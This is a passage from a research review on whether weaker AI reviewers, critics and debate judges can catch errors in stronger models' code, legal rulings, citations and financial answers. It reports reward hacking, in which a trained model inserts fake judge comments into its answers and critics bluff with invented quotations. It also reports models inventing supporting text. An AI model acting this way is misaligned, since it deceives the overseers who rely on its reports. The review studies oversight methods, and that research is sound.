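| Qwen3-235B | 28 / 19 | 90 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 / 62 | 100 / 0 |

Without test results, none of the reviewers was much better than chance. They rejected bad patches at most 10 percentage points more often than good ones, and two rejected good patches more often. Showing them only the patch did not help. Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine omissions in a separate set.

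This result is much worse than Farrag's or Mahmud's. The reviewer models are mostly older, but the task is also harder, because someone reviewing a patch may have to work out what should have changed elsewhere, whereas everything an isolated function does is visible to its reviewer. The author's ability may also matter, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests.

### What running the code adds

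In the last column of Guo and colleagues' table, the reviewers saw the results of the official tests that defined which patches counted as correct, so their scores don't show that they could catch errors themselves. Even when told that the patches had passed, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the correct ones. When a test is decisive, having a program apply the result directly is safer than asking a model to interpret it.

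New features rarely come with a complete set of tests. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model write a test for each issue and kept it only if the unpatched code failed it, since a useful test has to detect the missing behaviour. Of the patches that failed these tests, 82% were defective, compared with about 74% of all patches. Of those that passed, only 30% were acceptable, compared with about 26% of all patches, so the test results added little information. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. The full system, which also checked for errors in the code's structure and sent undecided cases to Llama-3.1-8B, detected 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones.

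In a simpler approach, Farrag ran the examples given in the task description and showed the reviewer the results. This lowered the false-alarm rate by only 1.5 points. Examples usually show the ordinary case, and most programs with subtle errors handle that correctly.

Running code also helps only if the reviewer runs the code under review. In another of Farrag's tests, OpenAI's Codex agent, which could execute programs while reviewing, caught every buggy program but rejected 18% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program. Running the rewrite can show that it works, but not that the original was broken.

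Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs the original program and the reviewer's fix on the same tests and inputs. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter reduced false alarms on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but raised the share of buggy programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%. Some of the remaining rejections were justified. When the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on a valid input, the fix usually matched the description.

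Tests can lead a reviewer to accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) uses the term "overfitting" for patches that pass all the available tests but are still wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an audit of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real issues, in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. In an earlier audit of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, 12.75% passed but were incorrect.

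A careful reader could in principle catch these errors. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways a model misses them, even with the correct patch for comparison. The model may assume what a function does without tracing it, or notice a difference between the patches and wrongly dismiss it as irrelevant.

A failed test can be misleading too. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" circuits worked correctly and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Reviewers rightly accepted most of them, and these six circuits accounted for half of all apparent misses. Before Mahmud removed them, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one author model, but nearly all of that apparent weakness was due to the incorrect labels.

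### Panels and the minority veto

A team that has no decisive test might ask several reviewers instead. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this at the National University of Singapore in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and the same 14 judged all of it. Human experts spent about 200 hours marking the feedback from five of the models, and marks already existed for a sixth. About 7.5% of the comments were wrong, either because the advice was incorrect or because it referred to code that wasn't there. These errors occurred naturally, but the same general-purpose models wrote and reviewed the feedback, so on average there was no expertise gap between writers and reviewers.

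Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but detected fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the most wrong comments, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. This leniency is the opposite of the strictness that Jin and Chen found. One possible reason is that the student's program really is faulty, so criticism of it sounds plausible even when it names the wrong fault. Whether models are too strict or too lenient seems to depend heavily on what they are reviewing, as it did in medicine.

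A majority vote of the 14 judges detected only 19.2% of the wrong comments. Jain and colleagues' minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object, detected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. Because wrong comments were rare, only about 36% of the comments it rejected would be wrong.

The veto was also less affected by missing answers. Nearly 10% of the judgments were unusable at first, often because a judge had not followed the required format. A missing judgment counts against a comment that needs a certain number of approvals, but not under the veto, which counts only objections. Jain and colleagues needed the human marks to find the threshold of four, so it is not a general rule.

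The veto's modest gain suggests that the judges overlook the same errors. If 14 judges each caught 20% of the wrong comments independently, seven or more would object to only about 1% of those comments. In fact, a majority vote caught 19.2%, while three or fewer judges objected to 69%. Lowering the threshold further would catch more wrong comments but also raise more false alarms.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Mahmud took five verdicts on each circuit from each of three reviewers. Each reviewer's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the circuits, so a vote could rarely change the result. A vote among three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. Varying the instructions helped with olympiad proofs, but none of these code studies tested that.

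If the aim is to estimate how good an author model is overall, biased judges can still be useful. Let *g* be the share of the author's comments that are valid, *s* the share of valid comments the judge accepts, and *d* its detection rate. The judge's approval rate is then

*gs* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)

Once human marks have established *s* and *d*, anyone can solve this for *g*. Jain and colleagues combined all 14 judges in this way, using marks for five authors, and their estimates for authors with known marks were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge's detection rate is the same for every author. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it falls as authors improve, in which case the formula would overestimate *g* for a new model stronger than those used for calibration. With *s* = 97% and *d* = 20%, each extra point of approval raises the estimate of *g* by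 about six points, so a small change in the judge's behaviour can cause a large error in the estimate.

### Reviewers at work on real projects

Real changes are larger and messier than test programs. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) had five models review 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). The best reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

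The drop from planted bugs to real ones is probably exaggerated. The researchers treated the lines that a bug fix removed or changed as the location of the bug, without anyone checking them, and such fixes often include formatting and unrelated tidying. On another set of 50 real pull requests, where people had chosen the comments a good reviewer should make, Haiku found 41% of the 136 issues, and 33% of its own comments matched one. Its F1 there was 0.364, still less than half its score on planted bugs. The researchers attribute most of the drop to the size of the changes, but the planted bugs were all in changes of 40 lines or fewer and most of the real changes were much longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of realism.

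They also report that combining two models' findings lowered the share of bugs found. This cannot happen if the combined findings include everything either model found, so the result is better ignored.

OpenAI has described a reviewer that developers use every day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some detection to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if the following is positive:

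P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the chance has to exceed 50%. A reviewer may therefore be right to leave out doubtful or minor problems, but a review with no comments is then weaker evidence that the code is correct.

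The reviewer found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. These percentages do not measure accuracy, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

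Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much thinking the reviewer needs to find bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of them even with a small thinking budget, but as the budget shrank, its detection rate fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so this may be because Codex had already avoided or fixed the bugs that the model detects easily. Neither this test nor the deployment figures can show how many bugs both reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

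## A weaker judge that hears a critic or a debate

A reviewer that can't find an error may still recognise one when another model points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue over an answer and a weaker judge, a person or a model, decides between them. Irving told Quanta Magazine that successive arguments break a large question into smaller parts that the judge can assess. The judge doesn't have to think of the objections, as Haiku had to when it cross-examined Sonnet.

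*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a case where a critic helped a weaker judge catch an error. The task was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching structure of points under a single root, so that its subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it. The total is smallest when all the other points sit directly under the root. With *n* points, the root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 has size 1, so the minimum is 2*n* − 1. The author model's program checked only that the total was at least *n*. The judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. When it also saw a critic's objection about the true minimum, it worked out the minimum itself and tried three points with a total of 3. The program's check allows that total, but the smallest possible is 5,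 so the judge rejected the program.

The judge could check this objection with simple addition. If a critic claims instead that a drug has a rare side effect, a judge that doesn't know the drug can only decide whether the claim sounds right. It may then reject a right answer because of a false objection, or accept a wrong one because of a false defence. For claims like these, debate works only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.

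### Earlier experiments

In the early experiments that hid a text from the judge, the text was typically a short story, and the judge had to answer a question about it from passages quoted by debaters who had read it. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this setting, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026). In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained models to debate in the same setting, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Much of the benefit may come from the quotations, which wouldn't help a reviewer that can already read everything but doesn't understand it.

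Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 study included questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability. On these questions, debate was only slightly better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in one early experiment believed the lone advocate about 90% of the time. Experimenters often had the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge this trusting would be wrong nearly half the time.

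### Eight pairs of stronger and weaker models

Elasky and colleagues let the author model choose an answer. A second copy of that model then acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The weaker judge saw the task, the answer and the critic's reasons. All the models are general-purpose, so this tests a gap in ability rather than specialization. The gap was large on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. It was smaller on programming-contest problems, where Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%.

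The table gives the judges' macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for identifying wrong answers and for identifying right ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores badly because its F1 for wrong answers is zero. Elasky and colleagues added the mathematics results when they rewrote their post in June 2026.

| Field | Author and critic / judge | Answer alone | Author's defence | One critique | Full debate |
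|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
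| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B / GPT-OSS-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairs as successes because they compare full debate with the author's defence. A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 may favour debate simply because judges agree with the author less often when they hear a critic. But balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, also rose in the same five pairs, by 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points.

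A more serious problem is that the baseline includes the author's defence of the answer, which someone who wants a review would not normally ask for. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, one critique raised the score by 0.068 to 0.185 in four pairs and by at most 0.023 in the rest. The success of GPT-OSS in mathematics disappears in this comparison, because the critic had only corrected errors that the author's defence caused the judge to make.

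A judge's score can improve even when it catches fewer errors. In code, the critique raised Qwen3.5-35B's detection rate by 35 points and left its false-alarm rate almost unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers, and the critique cut its false-alarm rate by 33 points, but its detection rate also fell by 8.5 points.

In the three code and logic pairs where debate helped, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second author without a critic did not help the code judges either. When two independent authors each defended their own answer, Qwen3.5-35B did about as well as with one author, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

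### Judges that summarise the critic

GPT-OSS-120B wrote a program that worked for every positive input but gave the wrong result for zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, confidently dismissed the objection with a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such case.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. When GPT-OSS-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had done its own checking in 67% of cases where it saw only the answer, but in 16% where it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61% to 25%. The judges that benefited in code and logic did their own checking in at least 97% of the cases with a critique.

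In both of the failed code pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying answers, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. In another test, a critique added much less when the judge was the same model as the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's model, the score for judging code from the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801. The score with a critique stayed at about 0.847, so the critique's contribution fell from 0.185 to 0.046. Simpler instructions raised the smaller judge's score without a critique to 0.746. Some of the critic's apparent value therefore came from making up for a poor prompt.

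Even the judges that benefited may have mostly copied the critic. In code and logic, their scores were within three points of the critic's. In the rewritten post, Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Part of this drop is due to difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect "rubber stamping".

If the judge only repeats the critic's verdict, it is simpler to use the critic as the reviewer. A weaker judge is worth adding if people trust it more than the critic, for example because the critic is the stronger model and might try to mislead them. This experiment doesn't test that case, because the critic was free to agree with the author and had no reason to deceive anyone.

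### Debates about unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues tested a harder case, in which one debater had to defend a false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, for example in the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges had no small example to work through, so they had to rely mainly on the arguments and what they already knew.

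Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. They had balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debate group was small enough that 57.6% is still compatible with guessing, but the improvement was statistically significant.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The stronger judges had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly.

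Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false belief about the topic in their instructions, which put them in roughly the position of a generalist with a misconception about a field. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but still missed the true statement about 80% of the time.

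Discussion among judges could make their judgments worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

### When the verdict trains the author

Developers can also use a reviewer's verdicts as the reward to train the author model. Errors that the reviewer misses then earn the same reward as right answers. Suppose 60% of an author's answers are right, 30% contain obvious errors and 10% contain convincing ones. The reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the convincing ones. In each round of training, the author learns to produce the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they appear among the accepted answers.

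| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60.0% | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| Obvious errors | 30.0% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Convincing errors | 10.0% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Reviewer's detection rate | 72.5% | 39.1% | 23.1% |

The author becomes more accurate, but the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors that remain. If the reviewer accepted 99% of the convincing errors but still only 95% of the right answers, the author's accuracy would peak at about 84% after two rounds and then decline. This example leaves out the new kinds of convincing error that real training can also teach the author.

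Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when AI agents research how to make future AI systems safe, training them on human approval concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also doubt that debate would solve the problem. Some of the smaller questions that a debate breaks the research into would still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is. The answers may also depend on one another. If ten reassuring papers share a false assumption, a judge that finds each one convincing may be far too confident overall. They don't test any of this experimentally.

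In a mathematics experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. With no critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but the trained model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its answers. About 90% of its answers contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the time it was 60% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

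Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as both author and critic. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that did not go to the author. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they trained it on the answer key. More importantly, it stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. Two simpler remedies, having the judge choose between two solutions and making the author number its steps, both failed.

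The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble with them, because it was rewarded only when the judge sided against the author. When the judge was not allowed to reason before its verdict, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the author's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply helped in that setting, although rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which involved no training.

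As a substitute for training, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each question and picked those that a weaker judge scored highest. On ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but made the chosen answers less accurate. Showing the judge a critique as well removed this effect. Selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, either on the 28 questions in the main experiments or on 30 randomly chosen ones, though these are small samples. The benefit from unselected critiques contrasts with Kenton and colleagues' early runs, in which a critic that did not train alongside the author was no better than no critic.

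Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to train critics separately. One critic had to classify solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do this well. Another was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unresponsive to the critic's arguments.

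## Legal and financial work, with and without an expert's reference answer

Giving a reviewer the correct answer did little good in a Polish law exam, though it seems a simpler remedy than giving it a critic. The exam selects members of the National Board of Appeal, which settles disputes over public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave the exam to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish-language model. In the written part, each model wrote a ruling on a set case. The models could search statutes, commentary and earlier rulings, while human candidates relied on memory.

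The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the three rulings. GPT-4o's instructions contained the marking criteria and a 12-point summary of the correct legal analysis. The table shows the examiners' mark followed by GPT-4o's. The totals also include 20 points for smaller criteria.

| Author | Structure (of 20) | Legal provisions (of 30) | Facts (of 30) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
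| GPT-4.1 | 18 / 15 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 / 18 | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik | 1 / 15 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three rulings and GPT-4o passed all three. GPT-4o's marks were also within five points of one another, while the examiners' marks spanned 29 points, so subtracting 50 points from each of GPT-4o's marks would not have helped much.

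At first, the examiners thought GPT-4.1's ruling looked almost like a lawyer's work. On a closer reading, they found that it dealt with a problem the case did not contain and relied on earlier rulings that had little to do with the dispute. Claude's ruling cited nonexistent articles and misinterpreted some real ones.

GPT-4o's mistake is clearest in how it graded Bielik's main error. In the case, a public buyer had rejected a bid because one document was incomplete. According to the summary given to GPT-4o, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask the bidder for the missing material. Bielik instead relied on Article 107(3), which covers a ban on adding documents. GPT-4o noticed this but called it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two of the 30 points, because it didn't recognise that the outcome of the case depended on which provision applied.

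In its comments, GPT-4o also missed a discrepancy that it could have found by simply comparing GPT-4.1's ruling with the summary. The summary described a panel of one member, but the ruling named several.

Three rulings are a very small sample, and the examiners knew that models had written them, which may have made them harsher. Harshness can't explain the non-existent articles. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o marked no good rulings, so nobody knows whether it would have given those higher marks. The models that wrote the rulings had search tools, but GPT-4o had the answer, so this tests whether a generalist can apply a legal marking scheme more than it tests an expertise gap. The result resembles that of the medical judges that approved wrong diagnoses despite having the correct one.

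### Checking a citation

Anyone with access to the statute can check whether a cited article exists, but deciding whether a real article governs a dispute takes legal judgement. The two kinds of error therefore need different reviewers.

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Searching a database of US case law would have exposed them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a check of 40,840 citations written by models. Academic indexes don't cover US case law, so the researchers looked for legal citations in CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions. Since no archive is complete, they recorded citations missing from it as unverifiable, not fabricated. Across all fields, 35% of the citations were unverifiable, which leaves many for a person to check.

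A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested models that write research reports. More than 94% of the strongest models' links worked, but only 39% to 77% of their cited claims were factually accurate.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and replaced them with wrong ones that were increasingly hard to spot: an unrelated case, another case cited in the same document, or a different page of the same case. The model read the passage and the cited text, then judged whether the citation was sound. No model wrote the passages, and the reviewers were given the source text, so the experiment mostly tests careful reading of legal text.

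The table gives results on court opinions, in per cent. For the last two columns, the model had instructions to check that the cited page itself supports the claim and contains any quoted words.

| Reviewer | Unrelated case detected | Case from same document detected | Wrong page detected | False alarms | Wrong page detected, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
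| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 73.6 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 66.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |

Nearly every reviewer caught nearly every unrelated case, but none of the 14 model configurations caught more than 61% of the wrong pages under the ordinary prompt. One passage quoted a court's statement that a company's claims must be read in context. Verma changed the page reference from 364 to 371, where the court describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with an invented sentence that it attributed to the page. In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly"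 or "explicitly" supported the claim. Such an explanation would probably reassure a lawyer who didn't read the page itself.

An ordinary text search would catch many of these misses, with no need for a better lawyer or model. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. The search would also raise some false alarms, because lawyers often shorten or alter quotations.

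On court opinions, the stricter prompt raised the detection rate for wrong pages by more than the false-alarm rate in 13 of the 14 configurations, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash, so balanced accuracy improved in those 13. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made models more suspicious in general, not more selective, therefore seems too pessimistic. The detection rates may also be slightly too low, because a different page of the same opinion sometimes supports the claim as well. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

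The false alarms would still be a nuisance. In a set of 1,000 citations where one in 20 pointed to the wrong page, Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt would flag about 26 of the 50 bad citations, along with 48 good ones.

Paying for a stronger reviewer may bring little benefit when the source is available. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models on 624 claims, each paired with a source. The topics included calculus, beekeeping and penguins, with only a little law. One claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, as a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook covers the right subject but calls the series an infinite sum, which contradicts the claim.

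Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 (0.750) for recognising claims that the source supported. It cost about 49 times as much per judgement as GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest F1 (0.649). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.724 at less than twice the cost of GPT-OSS-120B. The confidence intervals of all eight models overlap. That doesn't prove the models are equally good, but the case for paying for Opus is weak, particularly since Opus was one of the six models that drafted the answer key before a person reviewed it.

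Two other studies, both on scientific text, suggest the same thing. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a verifier with only 3 billion parameters separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as GPT-4o. In *CiteCheck* (2026), a system that retrieved the cited source scored 5.8 macro-F1 points higher than models that judged the citation directly. For checking citations, access to the source seems to help more than a stronger model.

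### The thin evidence on misapplied rules

None of these citation tests checks whether a rule applies to the case at hand, and there is little direct evidence on that. The Polish exam provides only three rulings and one judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the human expert on the legal arguments in FindTheFlaws, but those arguments concerned questions with two possible answers, whereas someone writing a ruling has to identify the questions.

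Verma also ran small exploratory tests on cases that criticise or distinguish one another. A court distinguishes an earlier case when it finds the facts too different for the earlier rule to apply. These tests suggest that confusing closely related cases may be even harder to detect than a wrong page, but they are too preliminary to support a detection rate for misapplied rules.

### Judging answers to finance questions

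Finance gives better evidence on how much a reference answer helps, because many finance questions have one right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test. Six general-purpose models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, with the financial professionals marking the finance ones. Five of the six models then judged the answers.

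One question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the task is to show the effect on its 2023 accounts. Under an international accounting standard, a company can spread the cost of a low-value lease evenly. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months to December. The company has paid only $3,000 of this, so it also records $4,875 as owed. An answer that gave the expense as $3,000 would look reasonable to a reviewer that didn't know the rule.

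The table shows how closely each reviewer agreed with the experts when judging one answer at a time, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is a simpler version of the score used for olympiad marks, and 0 again means chance agreement. Krumdick and colleagues split the results by whether the reviewer had answered the question correctly itself.

| Reviewer | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
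|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no reviewer did much better than chance on questions that it had got wrong. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.16, and it had got nearly a third of the finance questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in mathematics. This is a problem for using generalists to review specialists, because a specialist is most useful on questions that the generalist can't answer.

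An expert's reference answer raised agreement in every row, by far the most where the reviewer had answered incorrectly. It also let a weaker reviewer outperform a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 68%, but with a reference it reached agreement of 0.54 and 0.56, while GPT-4o without one reached 0.46 and 0.16. These figures cover different questions because the two models got different ones wrong, but Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen with a reference could also beat GPT-4o without one on the same set of answers.

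The advantage was less consistent in an easier test, where the reviewer had to choose between one right and one wrong answer. On questions that each model had itself answered correctly, Qwen with a reference and GPT-4o without one both scored 0.78. On questions that each had got wrong, Qwen scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.30.

A reference answer written by the reviewer is no substitute for one written by an expert. In the same test of paired answers, using its own references raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

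The reference also has to be correct. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five reviewers' overall agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's, and 0.21 with a subtly falsified one. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked nearly as well as the experts' own, at 0.61. Unchecked answers would be risky, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the older test were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

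The difference between the tasks probably explains why a reference helped so much in finance and so little in the Polish exam, since GPT-4o was the judge in both. A reviewer can compare $3,000 with $7,875 without understanding leases. To mark a ruling, it has to match several pages of argument against 12 points of law and decide how serious each departure is, and the summary did not include that judgement.

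### What fixed accounting rules can catch

A short program can catch some errors without a reference answer or a language model. For example, it can check that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity, as they must. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this approach on the financial statements of 43 large US companies, planting errors by changing one figure at a time, usually by 0.5% to 20%. A program with 15 fixed rules caught 52.8% of the 1,942 errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered statements.

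The lack of false alarms is unsurprising, because Panda chose rules that hold exactly in the unaltered data and filled in some missing figures to make the rules hold. The program caught every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a net income that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement. It caught only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year.

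Adding rules did not solve the problem, because with 30 rules the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered statement. Many of the extra rules assume that the statement lists every item in a total, which these simplified statements don't do. For example, a company's cash flow from investing includes acquisitions and sales of investments as well as equipment spending. A rule that compares the total with equipment spending alone will show a large difference even when the accounts are correct. A knowledgeable reviewer should be able to tell such a difference from a real error.

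Most of the models couldn't do so either. Panda tested 14 general-purpose models on the 43 unaltered statements and 62 with errors, after giving the models a list of relationships to check. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with balanced accuracies calculated from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6 | 0 | 75.8 |
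| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
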